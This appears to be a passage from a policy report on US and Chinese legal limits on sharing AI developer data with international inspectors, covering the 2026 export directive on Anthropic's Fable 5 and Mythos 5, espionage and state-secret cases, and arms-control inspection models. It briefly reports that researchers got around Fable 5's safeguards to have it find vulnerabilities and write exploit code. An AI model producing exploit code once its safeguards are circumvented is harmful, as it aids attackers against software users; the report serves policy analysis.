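BIS can also control an item without listing it, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2026 Commerce used one on an AI model.

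### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

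Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company needed a government licence before some of its researchers could use a model it had just put on sale.

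CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

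The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no technical details. Anthropic later said that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

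Anthropic objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic later tested the Amazon examples on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

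Kessler defended the decision to Congress in July. He said that BIS had based it on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing institute, was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The department has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders judge who was right. An international body might likewise know that a government considered a model dangerous enough to restrict, but not know why.

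Lutnick lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the text). Access returned the next day.

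When he withdrew the licence requirement, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

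### Was the directive legal?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

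The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers, but never the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. Members of Congress had also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

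Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, access does leak technology, though slowly. Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by comparing a model with ordinary software in the form that a computer runs, from which engineers can sometimes recover the source code. The deemed-export rule excludes that kind of software despite the risk, so the possibility of laborious copying doesn't seem to be enough to bring access under the rule. The comparison is a good one, though a court might still defer to the government on national security.

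The worldwide scope of Lutnick's order is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries, because the order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce what the factual basis was for the military intelligence risk and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to decide the case.

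So the question remains open, and the government has since claimed more power over remote access. The November 2026 rule that removed the old control on model weights also restricts how data centres can provide computing power from advanced American chips to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant exception to earlier guidance on cloud computing, and notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act. The new rule covers chips and doesn't require a licence for a foreigner to use an American model. But now that BIS regulates remote use of chips, it is less likely to think that remote use of models is outside its authority.

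### Would an international inspector have needed a licence?

The June directive would apply to nearly all of an international body's inspectors, because they would be foreign persons under the export regulations. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. The directive would apply whether the inspectors tested the model in Geneva or at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

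Hiring Americans would not solve the problem, because the definition also covers international organisations, so the inspection body itself would be a foreign person. An American inspector could perhaps have used Fable 5 on her own, but she could not have given her colleagues access or set up a shared account for the organisation.

The closest existing equivalent to such inspectors was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. It had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. From the evening of 12 June, the institute's foreign staff would have needed a licence under the directive to run another test. They were therefore shut out while the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the model was, which was when an independent opinion would have been most useful.

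To let inspectors in, Anthropic would have had to apply to Commerce for an individual licence, presumably naming the models, the recipients and the purpose. Commerce normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need their formal agreement. Commerce could therefore quickly close a model to the whole world on its own, but might have to consult three other departments before readmitting one team of inspectors. The House members asked what criteria and timetable Commerce would use for licences. Without an answer, neither the company nor the inspectors could have planned a visit.

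Commerce could more simply follow the model of the 26 June exemption by naming an international body as a trusted partner and covering its foreign staff in advance, as it did for American organisations with foreign employees. Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds in its temporary category for new technologies. Inspectors would then at least know before travelling which models needed permission. The US government could still reverse either arrangement.

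Inspectors are in a much better position outside an episode like this. No listed control on model weights remains, and BIS has explained since 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology behind it. Under that older reading, an inspector who sends prompts to a model and records the answers probably receives no controlled technology. An inspector who reads the training code might receive some if the code is controlled, because the deemed-export rule expressly covers source code. Foreign inspectors who want to avoid licence disputes should therefore test the running model first, and ask to see the code only if the tests leave a question that nothing else can answer.

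### When the theft of a file becomes espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 treats trade secret theft differently depending on who is meant to benefit. Section 1832 applies when someone steals a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, knowing or intending that the theft will hurt the owner. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. Section 1831 applies when the thief knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the thief expected any economic benefit.

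Under this law, the company still owns the information and can show it to whomever it likes. The information isn't a state secret, and an inspector who reads a file with the company's permission hasn't stolen anything. But section 1831 in effect treats the theft as a harm to the state as well as to the company. Officials who have prosecuted the theft of a file as an attack on the country may be reluctant to see the same company give a similar file to foreigners.

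Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google software engineer, is the main AI example. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips, software and networks Google uses to train AI models. He pasted the contents into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While still employed by Google, he was involved in one Chinese technology company and founded another. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

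Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of ordinary trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with 14 counts, one of theft under section 1832 and one of economic espionage under section 1831 for each of seven categories of trade secrets. The files were the same, but the espionage counts rested on evidence about whom Ding meant to help. His lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents properly, since thousands of employees could open them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

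The Act covers thefts that benefit a "foreign instrumentality", which includes any firm that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages. The more closely the Chinese state is involved with a developer, the easier it is for American prosecutors to treat a theft for that developer as a theft for China. A thief who sold the same file to an independent French start-up would probably face charges only under section 1832.

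### What this means for the four kinds of developer data

Model weights are private property, but officials can restrict them very quickly. Weights are not classified unless a company built them under a classified contract or trained them on classified material. They have been off the export control list since November 2026, and sending them to most allied countries probably needs no licence. However, an "is informed" letter about weights would have a stronger legal basis than Lutnick's did, because it is much clearer that weights are "technology" than that access to a model is an export. An international body that held its own copy of a model's weights would have to expect such a letter at any time, so it would do better to test the model on the company's premises.

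Some parts of a training record are more likely to be controlled than others. A figure for total computing power or a description of the data is unlikely to fall under any of these laws, which helps an agreement that sets its threshold by computing power. Export controls are meant for information like source code and detailed methods, and a secrecy order could cover a method if the company tried to patent it. Records from a large cluster may also contain details of chips and networks like those in Ding's files, and sharing some of these details with certain countries may already require a licence.

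Whether US law restricts sharing the results of a capability evaluation depends more on who ran it than on what it found. A company's own test of a model's hacking skills is a trade secret, which the company may show to a foreign inspector unless a specific control applies. The NSA can classify its own tests, so companies that want to keep the right to share their results have a good reason to run their tests first and keep government questions out of them. This approach doesn't work for tests about nuclear weapons, because a record of correct answers could be restricted data even if no official took part. Sharing detailed results on cyberattacks also requires some care, because export rules already cover certain hacking tools.

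A company can still share most incident reports, unless the incident happened on a classified system or the report includes working attack code. In practice, American officials may still see a report before any foreign inspector does. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant misuse and to share its threat intelligence reports with the government before publishing them. These promises give officials time to object to what Anthropic tells an international body, but not a legal veto. Anthropic also knows that officials can bring back the licence requirement.

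## How Chinese law and practice turn company information into state secrets

A Chinese official can classify a private company's information even if the government has never owned or paid for it. This is the biggest difference from the American classification rules, which depend largely on government ownership or control. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, as revised in 2024, bases classification on the harm a leak might do.

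Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists seven categories of state secret. They include defence and diplomacy, but also economic and social development, science and technology, and anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (the secrecy bureau) adds. Information qualifies only if leaking it could harm national security or interests, but the harm can be economic. An official could therefore argue that a training method is a state secret because a foreign competitor would gain from it. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept this broad definition from the earlier law.

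The law has three levels of secrecy, usually translated as top secret, secret and confidential. Secrecy normally lasts no more than 30 years for top secret information, 20 for secret and 10 for confidential. It should then end automatically, but it doesn't always. Dui Hua, an American group that campaigns for prisoners in China, describes the case of Xu Zerong, a historian who was sentenced to 13 years in prison for sending photocopies of 1950s books about the Korean War to a scholar in South Korea. The authorities still treated the books as top secret, although the 30 years had passed.

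### Who classifies, and how a company finds out

Central and provincial government bodies, and organisations they authorise, can classify information at all three secrecy levels. City-level bodies can use the lower two. In special cases, the national or a provincial secrecy bureau can give another organisation the power to classify (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart*, 2024). A private AI company would not normally have this power, but the law requires every company and citizen to keep state secrets.

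Officials classify information by consulting lists for each industry or field. Under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification rules in force since May 2025, each list has a catalogue that names particular secret matters, with their level, duration and permitted readers. A developer with access to the catalogue for its field could settle many doubts, such as whether training methods are listed. But the State Secrets Law only requires officials to publish these lists "within the relevant range", and a company that does no secret work may be outside that range. Since September 2024, bodies with the power to classify must also keep a list of their own secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). This helps officials classify consistently, but the requirement doesn't give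 outsiders access to the list.

Companies that work for the state get more warning. A government body that hires a company for secret work must sign a secrecy agreement with it, and companies that do secret weapons research need a special qualification. A developer with a military contract may therefore understand the rules better than one that only sells chatbots.

If it is unclear whether something is secret, the national or a provincial secrecy bureau decides. However, the relevant article refers only to state bodies and to organisations that already handle state secrets, so an ordinary company has no clear right to a ruling. A company might also hesitate to ask, because the bureau could rule that the information is secret. Under a separate article, investigators of a suspected leak can ask the bureau whether the material was secret. A company may therefore get its first official answer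 only after it has shared the information.

An American company, by contrast, usually learns of a restriction from a contract, a published list or a letter before it can violate the restriction. Nuclear information is the main exception. The uncertainty in China affects even routine legal work. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) advises lawyers who review Chinese files for foreign cases to consider that officials may designate information secret retroactively, and says it is often safest to keep the review inside China. Meeting in Hong Kong would not avoid the problem, because a 2024 law there also protects mainland state secrets. Lawyers would probably give a developer similar advice if an international body asked for its records.

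Some observers think foreigners exaggerate these risks. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, argues that the revision mostly makes officials' work more precise. Officials must now limit the lists to what is necessary and reasonable and review their secrets every year. They may also mark the secret passages in a document instead of classifying all of it. The law provides for discipline when needless classification has serious consequences. These changes are improvements, and marking passages could help inspectors, who could then read the rest of a document. But the changes constrain officials without giving a company a way to find out in advance what is secret.

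### Work secrets

The 2024 revision also brought "work secrets" into the law. These are matters that a state body, or an organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains while carrying out its functions. They are not state secrets, but a leak would have some adverse effect. The law leaves the detailed rules to a later regulation.

China's civil servants already had a duty to keep work secrets. Geotechnopolit compares these secrets to "controlled unclassified information" in the United States, which agencies restrict without classifying, and thinks the provision is aimed mainly at government staff. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* agrees that the law mostly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, but warns that other companies may come across such information when they deal with those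 agencies and companies.

The word "obtains" matters for AI developers because Chinese developers must file information about many public-facing models with the cyberspace regulator, including security assessments. The regulator could treat its copy of an assessment as a work secret, along with any questions it asked and conclusions it reached. The company could presumably still share its own copy, because the article doesn't cover information that a private company produces for itself, but sharing a copy that included the regulator's comments would be risky. An international body that wanted to compare the company's account with the regulator's would have to ask the Chinese government.

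### From commercial secret to state secret

Ordinary trade-secret law covers most of what a private developer knows. In February 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued new trade-secret rules, *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), which are based on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and took effect on 1 June. Article 2 requires businesses to follow principles including voluntariness and good faith when they obtain, disclose and use trade secrets. Under Article 3, regulators at city level or above generally handle cases about technical secrets. Article 4 encourages companies to build their own protection systems and to use certification and stored evidence to prove what secrets they hold.

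China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) describes the rules as an administrative update rather than a major reform, and mainly as a response to China's own technological development. Foreign expectations also played some part. When the regulator published a draft in 2025, it gave alignment with international trade rules as one reason, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases RFC for Regulations* (2025).

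The market regulator's rules could help inspectors slightly, because a company that has recorded exactly which methods it regards as trade secrets can tell a visitor which files to avoid. But the regulator doesn't decide what counts as a state secret, so a company that follows the rules perfectly can still be wrong about whether it may disclose something.

State-owned companies have known about this overlap for longer. In March 2010, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises companies owned by the central government, issued the *Interim Regulations on the Protection of Commercial Secrets of Central State-Owned Enterprises*. Under Article 3, a company must protect business or technical information as a state secret if it falls within the scope of state secrets. Under Article 11, if that scope changes to include information that was previously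 only commercial, the company must reclassify the information through legal procedures.

The final rules are narrower than some press reports suggested. ABC13's *Chinese court sentences Houston-area geologist to 8 years*, an Associated Press story, said that under draft rules the business secrets of major state companies qualify as state secrets. Most of the final text is about how a company should protect secrets that remain commercial, such as financial information, production methods and customer lists. Officials can still change the scope, however, so a company can't be sure that information will stay commercial. Central state-owned companies may also have the power to declare information a state secret themselves because of their administrative rank, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010) by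 the CECC, a US congressional commission on China.

These rules apply to central state-owned companies such as China Telecom, which runs data centres and trains its own language models. They don't apply to private developers such as DeepSeek, or to a company just because a city fund has bought some of its shares. But a central state-owned company that rents computing power to a private developer could hold some records of the developer's training run, and it has much stricter obligations than the developer. The rules also require secrecy agreements for outside audits and a secrecy review before a company discloses information for a stock market listing, including abroad. An AI inspection would probably face at least the same checks.

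### Xue Feng and the oil database

The case of Xue Feng shows how information sold commercially can turn out to be a state secret. Xue, an American geologist born in China, worked for IHS, a Colorado company that collects and sells energy data. In 2005 he and a manager at a Beijing oil technology company arranged for IHS to buy a database for $228,500. It gave the locations and reserves of over 30,000 wells belonging to the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation or its listed subsidiary, PetroChina. According to ABC13, a Chinese company had compiled the database to sell to China National Petroleum.

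State security agents detained Xue in November 2007. He told American consular officials that interrogators had burned him with cigarettes, and he didn't see a lawyer for about a year. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison. The Beijing manager also got eight years, and two researchers at institutes linked to PetroChina got two and a half each. A higher court rejected Xue's appeal in February 2011, and China released and deported him in April 2015.

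Officials probably classified the database only after IHS had bought it. Dui Hua's *Beijing Court Upholds Verdict Against American Geologist on State Secrets Charge* (2011) states this as fact. When the verdict came out, Joshua Rosenzweig, who worked for the group, said only that it was his understanding that the database "was not classified as a state secret until afterwards", according to China Economic Review's *US geologist gets 8 years under state secrets law*. CECC reports the same but cites Dui Hua, so it is not independent confirmation. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Spybusters (2010), China declared the data secret more than two years after Xue's 2005 purchase. Xue argued at his trial that the classification was retrospective, according to a Washington Post report summarised by MrWeb.

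The court answered this argument by relying on a statement from the secrecy bureau that the information was classified as secret or confidential, but it gave no date for the classification. The bureau may have meant that the data had always fallen within one of its lists, even though nobody had marked the database. If so, officials didn't change the rules after the sale, but Xue still had no obvious way to know them. Chinese courts can't question a secrecy ruling in a criminal case, according to a 2007 Human Rights in China study cited by CECC.

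The information wasn't especially hidden either. Xue told the court that the oil industry in other countries publishes such data. Dui Hua notes that about 2,000 of the wells were outside China or already widely known, and that IHS was still selling the data in 2011. Publication normally ends trade secret protection, but it didn't help Xue. Taking the data abroad seems to have mattered as much as obtaining it. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by China Digital Times, the prosecutors' basic charge was that Xue had helped move secret data out of China.

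That would worry an engineer if an international body asked for training records. Even if the engineer honestly believed the records were commercial and the company had agreed to share them, the secrecy bureau could later disagree. The comparison has limits, because China had long controlled oil information strictly, Xue's case came before two revisions of the State Secrets Law, and no similar prosecution over AI model data is publicly known. But even a small chance of prison could be enough to make an engineer refuse.

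### Stern Hu and Rio Tinto

In the Rio Tinto case, Chinese authorities did the reverse, reducing a state secrets case to one about commercial secrets. In July 2009 they detained Stern Hu, an Australian executive at the mining company, and three colleagues on suspicion of stealing state secrets. Rio Tinto had recently pulled out of a proposed $19.5 billion deal with a major Chinese state-owned company. The next month, the authorities reduced the accusations to bribery and infringing commercial secrets, which concerned iron ore sales to Chinese companies. In March 2010 a Shanghai court convicted all four and sentenced Hu to ten years in prison.

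Whether officials labeled information a commercial secret or a state secret greatly affected the possible sentence. CECC's *SASAC Issues New Commercial Secrets Regulations* (2010) explains that serious theft of commercial secrets then carried three to seven years in prison, while obtaining or supplying state secrets for foreigners could carry five years to life. Officials had made the more serious accusation first and later settled on the lesser one. A foreign inspector or a company's employee would have to consider how officials might describe the information at the time of an arrest, as well as what a court might later decide.

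China has since narrowed the gap between the two offences. In 2021 it raised the maximum sentence for ordinary trade-secret theft to ten years and created a separate crime of stealing or illegally supplying trade secrets for a foreign organisation or person. The new crime is similar to the American espionage offence used against Linwei Ding, but the foreign recipient needs no connection to a government. An employee who secretly gave a developer's files to an international body could therefore commit a serious crime even if nobody regarded the files as state secrets. If the company agreed to share them, there would be no theft, and the question would be whether the data was allowed to leave the country.

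### Data that can't leave China without approval

Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities, even if the data isn't secret or sensitive. A company that does so is usually fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company may lose its business licence.

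An international body that inspects AI models would not clearly count as a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. If it only wrote technical reports, the company could argue that Article 36 didn't apply. If its findings led to sanctions, Chinese officials would have a better case for treating it as law enforcement. Under the same article, authorities handle foreign requests according to treaties China has joined or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A treaty could therefore give the body a clear way to get the data, but a voluntary agreement with the company probably couldn't.

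Other rules depend on the type of data. "Important data" is data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked or misused it. "Core data", a stricter category, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, essential parts of people's livelihoods and major public interests. A company that wants to send important data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator also treats remote access from abroad as a transfer, so a company would need to pass the assessment before letting an inspector in Geneva read important data on a server in Hangzhou.

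These rules give companies more warning than the State Secrets Law does. Since March 2024, a company has had to submit data for assessment as important data only if the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important. Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* reports that, under measures in force since 20 August 2026, handlers of important data must assess its security every year, either themselves or through an outside assessor. This should at least force developers to work out where such data is, which inspectors would also need to know.

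The categories can still overlap with state secrets. The revised State Secrets Law requires state bodies, and organisations that handle state secrets, to protect data that becomes secret when combined. A single record about a power station may be harmless, but a large collection of such records could show where the grid is weak. AI developers combine very large amounts of data, so this provision could matter to any that also do secret work.

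### Export controls and the Manus purchase

China also publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 officials added several AI technologies to the part that requires a licence, including speech synthesis and systems that recommend content based on users' data. President Trump was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the entry on recommendation systems seemed to cover the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, so ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to sell it.

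A company needs preliminary approval before it can begin substantive negotiations with a foreigner over a restricted technology, and then a licence to export it. The controls cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation. An inspection isn't obviously any of these, particularly if the inspectors only ask questions and record the answers. If they took away source code for a listed algorithm, the company would have much more reason to seek a licence. The separate Export Control Law of 2020, which mainly covers military and dual-use items, can also apply to giving controlled items to foreigners inside China, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

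Companies can read the catalogue, so it is more predictable than the secrecy bureau's lists. It also leaves out a good deal, and no entry plainly covers the weights of large language models in general. Chinese developers have published many of their models' weights for download.

Moving abroad doesn't necessarily free a company from Chinese control. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with laws on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. The government later blocked the $2 billion deal, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

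The Manus decision and the American directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 both kept a private company's technology from foreigners without classifying it. An international body therefore could not rely on a list of classified subjects to know what it could see in either country. The Manus case may also bring more developer data under Chinese law. The Next Web reported that, after the decision, several Chinese start-ups, including the developer Moonshot AI, were considering moving their legal home back to mainland China.

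### Staff who need permission to travel

An engineer's knowledge can matter as much as a file, and Chinese law has long covered both. Under the State Secrets Law, people in posts that involve state secrets need official approval to leave the country. Officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. After people leave these posts, the rules restrict their travel and new employment for a period.

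Reports suggest that officials have extended similar limits to private AI companies. DeepSeek reportedly began collecting some employees' passports in March 2025, soon after its R1 model made it famous. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work to get approval before travelling abroad if the agencies considered them strategically important. It named Alibaba and DeepSeek as affected companies. Both this report and the earlier ones about DeepSeek relied on unnamed sources, so the general practice is plausible, but outsiders can't say exactly how many people it covers or what the order said.

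According to The Next Web's account of the Bloomberg report, the formal reason for restricting the researchers is that their work could give them access to information that officials may classify as a state or commercial secret. Under that wording, officials don't have to identify a secret, or even decide which kind it is, before they restrict the person who might know it. The Next Web adds that companies sometimes present the arrangement as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance, and compares it to an exit ban without court review.

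Officials may have motives besides secrecy for restricting travel. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had warned leading AI entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States, partly for fear that American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips. Officials may also want to stop talented people from moving abroad. Whatever their motives, an international body could not count on interviewing a Chinese developer's engineers in Geneva. It would have to send inspectors to China or speak to the engineers by video, and an engineer who needs permission to travel is unlikely to answer difficult questions without checking with someone first.

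### Applying the rules to developer data

Model weights are often the easiest part of a Chinese developer's work for international inspectors to examine. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an international body can download and test them without asking anyone in China. The Chinese government has generally tolerated such publication, which makes it hard to argue that the weights of an ordinary commercial model are state secrets. But the company may have a better model that it hasn't published. To find out, inspectors would need access to its private models, which officials could classify or restrict as technology exports, especially if the company had trained them for the military.

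Training records are probably the hardest data to get. They combine methods, which could fall under the science and technology category of state secrets, with datasets that may contain important data. They also show which chips the company used. Chinese officials would have good reasons to hide this, because it could reveal how well Chinese chips perform or whether the company obtained American chips despite US export controls. A total for computing power would expose much less than the full logs, but a cautious company would still want written permission to share it, because the company can't easily check whether the total is on a secret list.

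A company's own capability evaluations begin as trade secrets. In the United States, a company can keep control of its results by running its tests before the government does. This is less useful in China, where officials can classify a result no matter who produced it. They would almost certainly be interested in proof that a model can break into Chinese power stations, but probably not in a score on a mathematics test. If a government laboratory ran the tests, the results could be at least work secrets, and inspectors would need to approach the government instead of the company.

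Another rule limits incident reports. Since September 2021, China has barred people from sharing undisclosed software flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, other than the maker of the affected product. The maker must report such flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Members of the international body agreed to watch for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. If a Chinese model did this, its developer couldn't legally send the body the most convincing evidence, the flaw itself. The developer could describe the incident in general terms, or wait until the maker has fixed the flaw and published the details. Waiting would let the body check the claim properly, but by then other developers might have models that can do the same thing.

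## How the change affects a rival state's willingness to allow inspection

American and Chinese officials can forbid or allow a developer to show its data to foreigners, and a treaty could oblige them to allow it. Whether a government would sign such a treaty depends on what it hopes to learn about its rival and what it fears its rival will learn in return. Political scientists have mostly studied this choice for weapons inspections, which governments usually refuse.

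### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rivals could in principle avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing on the balance of power it would have produced. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom do this because the inspections that would show whether either side is cheating can also reveal information useful in a war. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is open enough to expose cheating, but not so open that it gives the monitoring state an advantage in a later conflict. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

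They model this as a bargaining game. One state may secretly arm, while the other monitors it and offers concessions as long as it doesn't arm. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees the new weapons. If it fails, the monitoring state still detects it with probability τ. The chance that cheating is exposed in any period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). For illustration, if the chance of success is 10% and the chance of detecting a failed attempt is 50%, the total is 55%.

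The arming state keeps to the deal if the reward it risks losing by cheating at least equals its expected gain from cheating, that is, if δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is what the arming state would gain from having the weapons, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future.

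This sets a minimum for τ. If spies and satellites alone can raise τ to that minimum, the two states don't need inspectors. If not, the arming state has to open up, which raises τ but also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some maximum level of openness, the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum. In the model, if inspectors learned nothing of military use, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting cheating was.

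How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what else the site contains. Coe and Vaynman compare an open country, where civilian firms with no role in security own the sites, with a closed one, where the military runs them. Inspections are much riskier for the closed country because its sites also hold other secrets. An AI developer can move from the first situation towards the second without changing its product. Once it trains a version for intelligence agencies or runs military work on the same computers, inspectors asking the same questions as before may come across things the government wants to hide.

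In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) separate two properties of technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart, and integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in military and civilian life. Inspections have to be more intrusive when distinguishability is low, and each inspection exposes more when integration is high.

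AI does badly on both, although some of it is easy to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this work to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Daley points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a big industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking only whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

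### How much risk of a leak is tolerable?

In a simple model, a state admits inspectors if the benefit, B, exceeds the chance of a leak, q, times the loss from a leak, L. The benefit includes reassurance about a rival and avoiding the suspicion that a refusal would cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit of inspection (B) is 2 and the loss from a leak (L) is 5. The state accepts inspection as long as the chance of a leak is below 40%. If L rises to 50, the chance must be below 4%, and B would have to rise to 20 to restore the 40% limit. L can rise even if the data and the inspectors stay the same, because the government may come to regard the loss as its own once it owns shares, its armed forces use the model, or its officials believe the training method could decide a war.

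The chance of a leak probably rises too, since foreign intelligence agencies will put more effort into stealing a more valuable secret. Secrets can also leak without anyone stealing a file. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking totals could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so officials have to guess what it might work out in five years, and cautious ones will assume the worst.

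Governments also use secrecy to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have shown how weak those forces were. Coe and Vaynman quote the First Lord of the Admiralty on the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. A government that has praised its leading AI company and encouraged allies to rely on it could similarly fear losing their confidence if inspectors found the company weaker than they believed.

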